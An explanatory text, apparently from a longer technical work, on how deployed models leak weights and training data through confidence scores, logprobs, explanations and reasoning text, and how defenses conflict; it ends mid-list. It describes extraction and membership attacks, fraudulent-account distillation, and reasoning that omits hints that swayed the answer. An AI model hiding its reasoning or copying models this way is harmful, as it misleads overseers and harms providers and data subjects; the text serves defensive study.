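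Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy, with over 99.9 percent fidelity, a network with 2,225 parameters and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 attack extracted a network with 100,000 parameters using about 3 million queries, but that such methods failed beyond the third layer. The paper's own attack worked on a network with eight layers of eight neurons each, and the copy closely matched the original on 73 percent of the input space. The attack required knowledge of the network's architecture and raw outputs computed at 64-bit precision. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has since shown how to recover the architecture of small image-recognition networks.

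An attacker who needs only an approximate copy of a model can train one on the model's answers. In *CUTPURSE* (2026), Magara, Zhang and colleagues copied classifiers of tabular data this way, using class probabilities without the explanations that some services also provide.

### How confidence reveals membership

Models tend to give higher confidence scores on their training records than on new ones, because training adjusted the weights to fit those records. The difference is usually largest when a model has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of the training data that don't apply to new cases. The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence score on it exceeds a threshold.

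Suppose that 80 percent of training records score above 0.95, but only 30 percent of other records do. An attacker who uses that score as the cutoff for guessing which records were in the training data is right 75 percent of the time in a test with equal numbers of each. But if only 1 in 100 of the people the attacker asks about was in the data, only about 3 percent of the guesses that someone was in it are right. Accuracy in a balanced test overstates the risk from an attacker who checks names at random. It reflects the risk more accurately when the attacker already suspects that a particular person was a patient.

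### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services show developers the logarithms (logprobs) of the highest few probabilities.

One safety use of logprobs is checking that a provider hasn't quietly changed a model after a customer tested it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" and comparing the logprobs of the first token in the reply. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the text of the answers.

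Logprobs also made it possible to steal part of a production model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the model's last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each token. If there are 2,048 internal numbers, then after 2,048 independent score lists, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker who collects lists until this happens learns the layer's width and can also calculate its weights, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the scores.

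The services showed scores for only a few top tokens but let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The attack used this feature to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full list of scores takes 25,000 queries. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

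OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing logprobs alone would not have stopped it, because Carlini and colleagues had a version that used only logit bias. That version needed 3.7 queries per token score instead of 0.25.

The main providers now differ in whether they return logprobs. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but not in 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the newest GPT model in the study, still returned them. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found logprobs at 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers.

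A user without logprobs can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Hsiao warned models that they had been overconfident and told them to argue for both "true" and "false" before answering. On tests of factual accuracy, this cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.9 to 3.8 percent. Stated confidence can therefore replace logprobs for deciding which answers a person should check. An attacker can train a copy of the model on the stated numbers, but the 2024 attack can't use them because they don't come directly from the last layer. Chauvin and colleagues' test still needs logprobs because it depends on tiny shifts in exact probabilities.

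### Returning only labels

The most drastic defense is to return only the label, such as "benign". The hospital then can't tell which 100 images to review. It can still watch for drift by tracking how often the model returns "malignant", but it won't notice if the model's confidence drops while its answers stay the same.

For a logistic regression, an attacker can search along a line of inputs for the point where the label flips, which is where the log-odds are zero. Enough of these points reveal the boundary between the labels. They don't reveal the scores, since doubling *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* would leave every label unchanged. A fraudster who wants to avoid detection needs only the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues reached over 99 percent fidelity on logistic regressions with an average of 827 label-only queries, and 98 to 99 percent on small neural networks with about 108,200 queries.

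Withholding scores protects the exact weights of a deep network much better. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer from labels alone. They needed about 5 billion queries for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of inputs, though these inputs were random noise rather than the kind of images the networks had learned to classify. At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, even the smaller attack would cost about $2.7 million. The team's earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), found that a necessary step in label-only extraction can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

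Returning only labels does much less to protect membership. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) added random noise to a record and counted how often the label changed. Training records tend to lie farther from the model's decision boundary, so their labels change less often. The table shows how often attacks guessed membership correctly on four standard datasets, where random guessing would be right half the time. MemGuard is a defense that alters the scores but never the label.

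| Dataset | Attack using full scores | Same attack against MemGuard | Attack using only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard completely defeated the attack that used scores but had no effect on the one that used labels. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) warns that hiding scores is easy but may not protect privacy enough. The tests of these attacks were balanced and used models that had overfitted to at most 10,000 records, so the percentages are probably too high for a model trained on millions. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks usually need many queries and perform poorly when the attacker can tolerate few false positives.

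Changing how the model is trained is a more effective defense. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differential privacy and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced the leak. Both made the models much less accurate, which is a safety problem in a hospital, but differential privacy reduced accuracy only slightly when they started from a model already trained on other data. Training a model to resist manipulated inputs, by contrast, can make membership easier to infer.

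### Rounding, noise and coarse bands

Slight rounding does little harm to people who use the scores for safety, since no physician needs to distinguish 55.12 from 55.13 percent. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals did not hinder extraction. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using only labels. Coarser rounding hides differences that matter when errors are rare. For example, 99.6 and 99.99 percent both round to 100, but they imply one error in 250 and one in 10,000.

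**Random noise** makes decisions near a threshold unreliable. Suppose a hospital refers every image that scores below 0.90, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. An image with a true score of 0.92 then falls below the threshold about a third of the time. An attacker can reduce the standard deviation to 0.005 by averaging 100 repeated queries. If the service always adds the same noise to the same input, the attacker can average over slightly different inputs instead. Logprobs already fluctuate between identical requests, and Chauvin and colleagues overcame this by averaging ten answers.

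**Coarse bands** preserve more of the score's value. A service might report only whether the probability is below 60 percent, between 60 and 90, or above 90. The hospital can still refer images in the middle band and watch for drift in each band's share of images, but it can't choose its own threshold.

An attacker can still extract the model from bands, because the exact log-odds are known wherever the band changes. In the two-feature model with *x*₂ = 0, the band changes at *x*₁ = 0.70, where the log-odds are 0.41, and at *x*₁ = 1.60, where they are 2.20. Dividing the difference in log-odds by the difference in *x*₁ gives about 2, the true *w*₁. Ten queries can locate each change to within a thousandth of the range searched, so copying the whole model takes about 30 queries instead of 3.

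The service could also let the hospital set the threshold, and then return a label for each image, with a note to refer doubtful ones to a physician. The hospital could then hand off the right cases without seeing any scores. But it must not be able to change the threshold for every query, because submitting one image at ten different thresholds would reveal its score to within a thousandth.

### Trusted users and query limits

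A provider can give **full scores only to authenticated users**. A hospital with an account then gets everything it needs, but an outside researcher without one can't check the model's calibration. The public can still run label-only attacks, and someone who steals a hospital's password can use the full scores. The hospital's own staff could copy the model too, so the provider has to rely partly on deterrence, as with break-glass access to patient records, but deterrence is weak because 41 extraction queries are hard to spot among thousands of ordinary ones.

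**Query limits** work best against attacks that need many queries. The table assumes a limit of 1,000 a day and one account:

| Attack | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a logistic regression from full scores | 41 | Less than a day |
| Infer one record's membership from labels | 2,500 | 3 days |
| Copy a small neural network from full scores | 11,125 | 12 days |
| Copy a small neural network from labels | 108,200 | 109 days |
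| Extract a network with four hidden layers from labels | 5.3 billion | 14,500 years |

An attacker with 100 accounts could do all but the last of these within two days. To prevent this, the provider would have to pool and analyze queries from all its users, which Carlini and colleagues warn can create serious privacy risks. A limit of 1,000 would also block a hospital that screens 5,000 images a day. The provider would have to raise the limit for the same customers who receive full scores, so extraction would be easiest for them.

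## Explanations and reasoning text that reveal the model

A skin lesion classifier that reports "malignant, 70 percent" doesn't show the physician what the prediction was based on. If it was based on a ruler next to the lesion, the physician should ignore the prediction and the hospital should report the fault. Many services therefore return an explanation with each prediction, and many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Explanations and reasoning text help people catch errors before they cause harm, but they can also contain much more information about the model than a confidence score does, which makes the model easier to copy.

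### Four kinds of explanation

An **input gradient** measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each input feature. For images, engineers often display it as a heat map over the pixels. **LIME** makes many altered versions of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs that is valid only near that input. **SHAP** takes the difference between the model's prediction for an input and its average prediction and divides it among the features, crediting each with its average effect when added to combinations of the others. A **counterfactual explanation** is a similar input that would have led to a different decision, such as the same loan application with $4,000 more income.

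| Explanation | What a user or accident investigator learns | What a copier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Which pixels a pedestrian detector reacted to | The slope of the model at that input |
| LIME | Which features pushed this decision, and in which direction | A rough local copy of the model, and feature values to try next |
| SHAP | How far each feature moved this prediction from the average | Which features matter most |
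| Counterfactual | How much brighter the scene had to be for the detector to find the pedestrian | A point just across the decision boundary |

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concluded that no kind is always unsafe. The risk depends on what the attacker wants and already knows, and on how the attacker obtains the explanation. They found five routes:

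- **The service returns it** in reply to the attacker's own query. The provider can reduce the detail or limit the queries.
- **The attacker computes it** from ordinary predictions. Switching off the explanation feature doesn't prevent this.
- **Another person's explanation leaks**, for instance because a loan applicant posts it online or a thief steals it from storage. Query limits are useless here, and the provider has to protect the report itself.
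- **An insider computes it** with access to the model or its training system.
- **The company publishes a simplified model** that explains the original as a whole. It can't take this back later.

### Why one gradient gives away a linear model

In a linear model, raising a feature by one unit changes the output by that feature's weight, so the gradient at any input is the list of weights.

Logistic regression needs one more step because it converts the weighted sum into a probability *p*. Its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). At the input (0, 0), the two-feature model that an attacker could copy with three exact scores returns *p* = 0.269 and the gradient (0.393, −0.197). Dividing the gradient by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.197, gives the weights 2 and −1. At this input, the log-odds of *p* equal the constant, −1. The attacker therefore gets all three parameters from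 one query, and one query would also be enough for a model with 784 features.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues copied models that recognize handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. Copying a logistic regression took one query that returned a gradient, compared with 784 queries without gradients. A copy of a small convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On two larger networks trained on small color photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradient over several noisy versions of the image, a common way to make heat maps clearer, made practically no difference to the attack.

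Part of the reduction in queries reflects how much information each reply contains, since the gradient for one output on a 784-pixel image is 784 numbers. An attacker who receives exact scores can estimate the same gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 785 queries. Returning gradients therefore greatly reduces the number of queries needed to get information that was already available from exact scores. The theoretical results of Milli and colleagues follow the same pattern. For a network with one hidden layer of *h* neurons, their method needs on the order of *h* log *h* gradient queries, and about *d* times as many without gradients if the input has *d* features.

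Gradients also help attackers who have no suitable images to send. Such an attacker can train a generator, a second network that produces inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the original's output changes with its input. Gradients provide this information, and without them the attacker has to estimate it from additional queries.

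In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) compared copying a model with and without gradients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The original model was 95.5 percent accurate. After 20 million queries, the copy made with gradients reached 92.3 percent accuracy and the copy made without them reached 80.6 percent. Oksuz and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, the attack with gradients needed 2.5 million queries to match the accuracy the other attack reached after 20 million.

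These figures may overstate the advantage. The gradient-free method's developers had reported 88.1 percent accuracy, so Miura and colleagues were comparing their attack with a weaker reproduction of that method. In the 2021 tests, gradients gave no advantage on a set of house-number photographs.

### Counterfactuals mark the boundary

A counterfactual helps someone copy a model because it is a point just past the boundary where the model's decision changes. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, requested a counterfactual for each query and trained a copy on the queries and counterfactuals. One of their target models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows the copy's fidelity after 1,000 queries.

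| What the attacker knew about the training data | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Had similar records to send | 94–95% |
| Knew how often each value of each feature occurs | About 93% |
| Nothing about its distribution | About 84–86% |

Fidelity rose further when the service returned several different counterfactuals for each query. This variety helps applicants, because one may be able to pay off a debt while another can only work longer hours, but it also gives the copier more information about the boundary.

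With few queries, the copied boundary tends to be in the wrong place. Suppose a lender approves every score above 50. The attacker sends 20, which the lender rejects, and receives 51 as the counterfactual. If the copy's boundary is midway between the two scores, it is at 35.5. *DualCF* (2022) corrects this by having the attacker also request a counterfactual of the counterfactual. If the reply is 49, the copy's boundary is at 50.

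An attack that Khouna, Ferry and Vidal published in 2025 can recover some decision trees exactly. But Magara and colleagues point out that it requires the service to find the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker specifies, which real services rarely do.

Attacks that use counterfactual explanations are hard to detect. Aïvodji and colleagues chose all their queries in advance, so a monitor couldn't have caught the attack by looking for queries that depend on earlier answers.

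### Comparison with the same attacker

A successful attack that uses explanations doesn't show that the explanations were responsible. Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring

added leakage = success with the explanation − success without it,

while keeping the attacker's method, data and number of queries the same. "Success" might mean fidelity, or the share of training records that the attacker identifies.

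Aïvodji and colleagues' comparison may overstate how much counterfactuals help, because the copies made by their conventional attack had probably learned almost nothing. On the census model, that attack reached only 81 percent fidelity with 8,059 queries. The copy predicted income correctly for 76.06 percent of people, but about 76 percent of people in the data earned $50,000 or less, so a copy that gave everyone the same answer would have done as well. The credit card results have the same problem. The conventional copy was 77.86 percent accurate, and about 78 percent of customers did not default. A better attack without counterfactuals might have closed much of the gap. The 93 percent is still good evidence of what an attacker can achieve with counterfactuals.

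Oksuz and colleagues cite a cleaner comparison by Yan and colleagues (2022), who used the same experimental design to train copies of image classifiers with and without explanations. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

Magara and colleagues analyzed AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday on classifiers of tabular data. AUTOLYCUS starts with a few records, requests explanations of the service's predictions, changes the features that the explanations rank highest, and sends the altered records as new queries. The explanation method LIME also groups numbers into ranges, such as incomes from $30,000 to $45,000, and the attack tries the edges of these ranges as new values.

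Magara and colleagues replaced one part at a time to find out which part helped. They used all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of classifier.

| Comparison | Average change in fidelity |
|---|---|
| Features ranked by SHAP instead of chosen at random | −0.2 points |
| Features ranked by LIME instead of chosen at random | −0.6 points |
| LIME's range edges instead of steps from the current value | +6.7 points |
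| The service's range edges instead of the attacker's own | −0.7 points |

Only the third effect was clearly different from zero. The last comparison covers the 12 combinations in which the edges reliably helped. By default, LIME places the edges at quartiles, the values that divide its background data into four equal groups. The model has no influence on them, so anyone with similar data can calculate them. The service's edges raised fidelity by as much as 40.9 points, and in the same combination, edges that the attacker calculated from one record per class raised it by 40.7.

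Magara and colleagues then built Cutpurse, an attack that calculates its own range edges and never requests an explanation. It also sends records unlike those already tried, and searches for the boundary between pairs of records that received different answers. Its average fidelity was 80.1 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for AUTOLYCUS with LIME's full explanations. AUTOLYCUS fell to 69.6 percent when the service withheld the range edges. A provider that tested only AUTOLYCUS would wrongly conclude that withholding the edges had solved the problem.

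The result has several limits:

- **Categories.** On the two datasets without true numerical features, Cutpurse did 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS with explanations, because categories such as colors have no meaningful quartiles.
- **Some tree models.** SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and 6.9 points for a random forest trained on data about mushrooms.
- **Missing classes.** When the attacker had examples of only about a third of the classes, the service's edges were worth 5.4 points more than the attacker's own.
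- **Favorable conditions.** The attacker received class probabilities, had some realistic records, and knew what type of model to train.

The study also didn't test neural networks, gradients or counterfactuals. It therefore doesn't contradict the gradient results, and the two together suggest that a provider should consider how many queries an attacker would need to replace each explanation. An attacker needs no queries to replace LIME's default edges. Cutpurse takes eight queries to find a point near the boundary, by repeatedly halving the distance between two records, though this usually isn't the nearest boundary point. Getting the gradient for a 784-pixel image takes 785 queries with exact scores, and more if the provider rounds them. Withholding gradients can therefore considerably slow an attacker who is copying the model, while withholding LIME's output from a loan applicant may mostly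 harm the applicant.

### Private records

Explanations can also reveal whose records were in the training data. Training records tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than other records, so a long distance between a record and its counterfactual suggests that the record is a member of the training set. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this on models trained on 5,000 records each. They measured the percentage of members an attack identified while wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members. Random guessing would identify 1 percent of members.

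The best attack identified 5.13 percent of members in data on home equity loans. On census and hospital data, the best results were about 1.6 percent, and several variants did no better than guessing. As with confidence scores, even the best attack is useful mainly against people the attacker already suspects of being members.

In the 5.13 percent case, the attack also had to reverse its rule. The program that produced the counterfactuals tended to generate points close to the training data, so members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were. An attacker would first have to discover this, for example by training similar models. On artificial data, the attack improved as the number of features grew, which suggests that detailed medical records are at greater risk than short application forms.

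A 2024 attack by Han Liu and colleagues altered the parts of an image that an explanation marked as important and measured how the model's confidence fell. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it identified 2.2 to 3.7 percent of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of other images. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

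Model inversion can expose someone whose record was not in the training data. Suppose a lender's linear model adds half a point for every $1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns $50,000. If the SHAP explanation shows that income lowered an applicant's score by 10 points, the applicant earns $30,000, which is $20,000 below average. Someone who posts the explanation to complain about a rejection may disclose their income to anyone who knows the model.

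Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed that this recovery is exact for linear regression with exact SHAP values. For more complex models, Xinjian Luo and colleagues (2022) sent their own records to commercial services and learned to work backward from the explanations. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had not received these attributes, because other features correlated with them.

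### What protection costs

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried to make 15 explanation methods reveal less about whether a record was in the training data. Where a method had adjustable settings, they searched for safer ones. For the other methods, they capped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. These changes reduced the leak by 46.5 to 95 percent and made the explanations at most 3.3 percent less useful on average.

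The small measured loss of usefulness may not mean that the explanations stayed useful, because the researchers measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A blank heat map would score perfectly on that measure. They also chose the defense's settings to defeat the same attack they used to measure the leak, so an attacker who adapts might do better. However, that attack had an unusual advantage, since it was developed on a model trained with some of the target's own training records. A more conventional version identified between 0.07 and 0.52 percent of members while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of non-members, so it was often close to guessing.

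Slightly altering the explanations does little to prevent model copying. Oksuz and colleagues report a test in which it changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. MemGuard, a defense that alters confidence scores, didn't stop Han Liu and colleagues' attack because the explanations remained unprotected.

Differential privacy can give a guarantee. If the whole process that produces a counterfactual satisfies it with parameter ε, Pawelczyk and colleagues show that no attacker's balanced accuracy at guessing membership can exceed

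1/2 + (1 − *e*^−ε)/2.

This limit is about 55 percent for ε = 0.1 but 82 percent for ε = 1, so strong protection requires a small ε and therefore a lot of noise. The noise can reduce the model's accuracy and move its decision boundary, which may leave a rejected applicant with a harder change to make. The guarantee covers only the training data, so an attacker can still copy the model or work out an applicant's income from a SHAP report. Oksuz and colleagues report that a separate method, which adds differential privacy to the counterfactuals themselves, reduced copying almost to the level possible without counterfactuals while keeping some of their value to users.

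Restricting who receives explanations, and how many, often requires a smaller trade-off. An accident investigator needs a few exact explanations for one crash, and the manufacturer can compute these without offering explanations to the public. A loan applicant needs an explanation for one real application, whereas Aïvodji and colleagues' attack needs hundreds of explanations to copy the model. A lender could therefore explain only decisions on verified applications. This wouldn't stop Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack, which needs only one counterfactual explanation for each person.

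### The reasoning text of language models

Oksuz and colleagues found few well-developed privacy attacks on the explanations of language models. But developers of **reasoning models**, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are familiar with the conflict.

Suppose a nurse asks a model for a 44-pound child's dose of a drug given at 10 milligrams per kilogram, and the model answers "440 milligrams". If the reasoning contains "10 × 44", the nurse can see that the model didn't convert pounds to kilograms and that the correct dose is about 200 milligrams. But reasoning text can omit things that influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints that changed their answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time.

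A rival can use the same text for **distillation**, training one model on another's outputs. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model with visible reasoning and used about 800,000 examples, most of them with worked reasoning, to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved 47 percent. This shows that distillation works well, but measuring how much the reasoning contributed would require training another copy on the same answers without the steps.

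Other developers have disclosed less. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and showed users a summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to avoid training the model to make its reasoning presentable, since such training could hide signs of misbehavior, but it also didn't want to show users unfiltered text. Hiding the text can therefore help a developer's safety staff while making outsiders depend on that staff. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but three months later it began summarizing the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models. Developers who needed the full text could ask Anthropic for access. Google also switched from full reasoning to summaries for Gemini that spring.

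Summaries haven't ended attempts at copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, though the reconstructed steps may differ from the original ones. This resembles an attacker computing an explanation without the service's help. The same month, Google reported detecting more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

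A summary is a reasonable compromise for most users, but it could leave out the "10 × 44" that the nurse needed to see. There is a good case for giving the full text to vetted readers, such as hospitals, accident investigators and safety researchers, because they need far fewer examples than a copier does. Limiting volume alone wouldn't be enough. If every account could view 50 full texts a month, 24,000 fraudulent accounts could collect 1.2 million in the first month, more than DeepSeek used. If only 300 verified institutions had that allowance, a copier would need more than four years to collect 800,000 texts, even if every institution cooperated.

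## Machine learning defenses that weaken one another

Developers apply several protections while training a model, including differential privacy. These all act on the same weights, so one can weaken or undo another. Most of the resulting conflicts are between two security requirements, and they affect safety only if the model's mistakes can injure someone.

### Four protections

**Adversarial training** makes a model resist small changes to its inputs. An attacker can often alter a model's answer by changing the input too slightly for a person to notice. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) gives the example of a model that mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. In adversarial training, the developer searches for the most misleading small change to each training image and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. The safety case for a driverless car might rely on this training.

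**Differentially private training** is the noise-adding method described earlier. It also caps how much any one record can adjust the model at each step.

**Watermarking** helps an owner prove that somebody stole a model. For example, the owner of a model that classifies animals and vehicles might add 100 pictures of traffic signs with random labels to its training data. If a suspect model gives those pictures the same labels, it is probably a copy.

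**Poison removal** protects a model from tampered training data. Developers can delete unusual records before training, retrain the finished model briefly on clean data, or prune weights that respond mainly to poisoned records. They often use these methods to remove a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern, such as a white square.

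### How robust training exposes its training records

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier in the following way:

1. Ordinary training fits the model to each training image. Adversarial training also fits it to slightly altered versions of that image.
2. Each training image therefore has more influence on the weights.
3. The resistance carries over poorly to new images, because the developer enforced it only around the training images.
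4. The gap in confidence between training images and new ones widens, which helps an attacker who guesses membership from confidence.
5. The attacker can often do better still by altering a record first and checking whether the model stays confident.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) demonstrated this with six robust training methods. The table shows the results for one of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The first column gives the largest change to any color value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Random guessing would identify membership correctly half the time.

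| Change the model was trained to resist | Correct on altered training images | Correct on altered new images | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

The gap in robustness explains nearly all of the leak in the last row. Suppose an attacker guesses that an image was in the training data if the model still classifies it correctly after the alteration, and that it was new if not. The attacker is right for 96.1 percent of training images and 53.4 percent of new ones, an average of 74.7 percent.

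Closing the gap should therefore improve both robustness and privacy, and in one test it did. Song and colleagues added a penalty that made a model trained on clothing images treat altered and unaltered images more alike. Its accuracy on altered new images rose from 68.1 to 78.7 percent, and correct membership guesses fell from 64.5 to 51.5 percent, but its accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 90.9 to 87.0 percent. The penalty was less effective on face images, where the attacker's advantage over random guessing was still more than twice as large as with ordinary training. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict is fundamental.

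### Later corrections

The results of the 2019 attacks may be misleading. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier attacks were worse at identifying the records most at risk than an attack that captures how much a model has memorized each record. When tested with this attack, models with stronger robustness were not more vulnerable.

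Luo and Li's results also suggest that a more robust model need not leak more about its training data. They compared two methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and measured leakage with LiRA, an attack that tries to identify which records a model was trained on. LiRA wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of non-members. The more robust model classified 44.4 percent of altered images correctly, and LiRA identified 12.1 percent of its training records. The other model classified 36.0 percent correctly, and LiRA identified 20.3 percent of its training records. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained model, so it can't show how much adversarial training itself adds to the leakage.

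Adding differential privacy to the second model lowered its accuracy from 81.3 to 38.6 percent on unaltered images and from 36.0 to 23.9 percent on altered images. Luo and Li instead proposed a penalty aimed at the unusual records that models tend to memorize. It cut the leak from 20.3 to 12.4 percent and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both kinds of image. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the leak fell only from 67.2 to 64.7 percent. The penalty also lacks the privacy guarantee that differential privacy provides.

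These percentages may overstate the risk to a carefully trained model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that standard measures against overfitting greatly reduce LiRA's advantage without making the model less accurate. It also reports that the records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates vary from run to run.

The evidence that privacy and robustness conflict is now stronger for model inversion. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) reconstructed faces from models whose weights the attacker could read. Earlier research had found that less robust models leaked less, but several newer privacy defenses seemed to protect faces without reducing robustness. Smith and colleagues suspected that the standard attack was simply failing against these defenses. After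 they changed how the attack measured its errors and made its steps ten times larger, the share of reconstructions that a separate face recognition model matched to the right person rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent against one defense.

Robustness predicted leakage fairly well across 13 training conditions when a more robust recognition model judged the reconstructions from the stronger attacks. A likely reason is that robust models rely on features people can see, such as the shape of a face, so reconstructions from them are recognizable. But the measured leakage depends heavily on the judge. For one adversarially trained model, the usual judge recognized 43 percent of the reconstructions and the robust judge recognized 90 percent of them. The attack also needs the model's weights, so these results are little evidence of how much a model leaks when outsiders can only query it.

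Other combinations of defenses have given mixed results. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), adversarially trained models are often easier to copy, and privacy-preserving training sometimes makes models less robust but doesn't have to.

### Proof of ownership

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to test three ways of proving ownership, combining each with private training and with adversarial training. The three methods were watermarks, radioactive data, and dataset inference. Radioactive data marks training images with faint patterns so that their owner can tell whether a model learned from them. Dataset inference checks whether a suspect model responds to the owner's training records the way the original model does.

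| Ownership method | With private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Watermark fails | Watermark works, but the model is less robust |
| Radioactive data | Weaker, but still works | Mark becomes undetectable |
| Dataset inference | Works | Works |

A watermark requires the model to memorize a few odd images, but private training is designed to prevent such memorization. On handwritten digits, private training reduced the model's accuracy on the watermark images from 97 to 36 percent, although the model still classified 97 percent of ordinary digits correctly. Radioactive marks resemble the small changes that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore.

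More surprisingly, adding a watermark made the model less robust. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on altered images fell from 82 to 65 percent. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labeled images make it easier to find a small change that misleads the model.

The researchers counted a loss of more than 10 percentage points in robust accuracy as a conflict, so the drop from 95 to 88 percent on digits did not count. A carmaker might find a loss of that size unacceptable.

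Adjusting the settings did not make the defenses work well together. Loosening the privacy limit still left accuracy on the watermark images below 50 percent. Training against smaller changes removed the conflict between watermarking and robustness for clothing images, but left the model without meaningful protection against larger ones.

Training on the watermark images separately, without the privacy noise, worked better. It fully restored the watermark on images of digits and clothing, and raised the watermark's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 12 to 67 percent. The privacy guarantee no longer covers the whole training process, but this may not matter if the watermark images contain nothing private. The same approach did not resolve the conflicts with adversarial training.

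Dataset inference avoided all these conflicts, but it could lead an owner to accuse an innocent competitor. When Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 in half and trained a model on each half, the method wrongly identified one model as a stolen copy of the other.

### Predicting conflicts without training

Testing every combination of defenses is expensive. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a short procedure called Def\Con that predicts whether two defenses will conflict:

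1. Check whether both act at the same stage: before, during or after training. If they don't, go to step 3.
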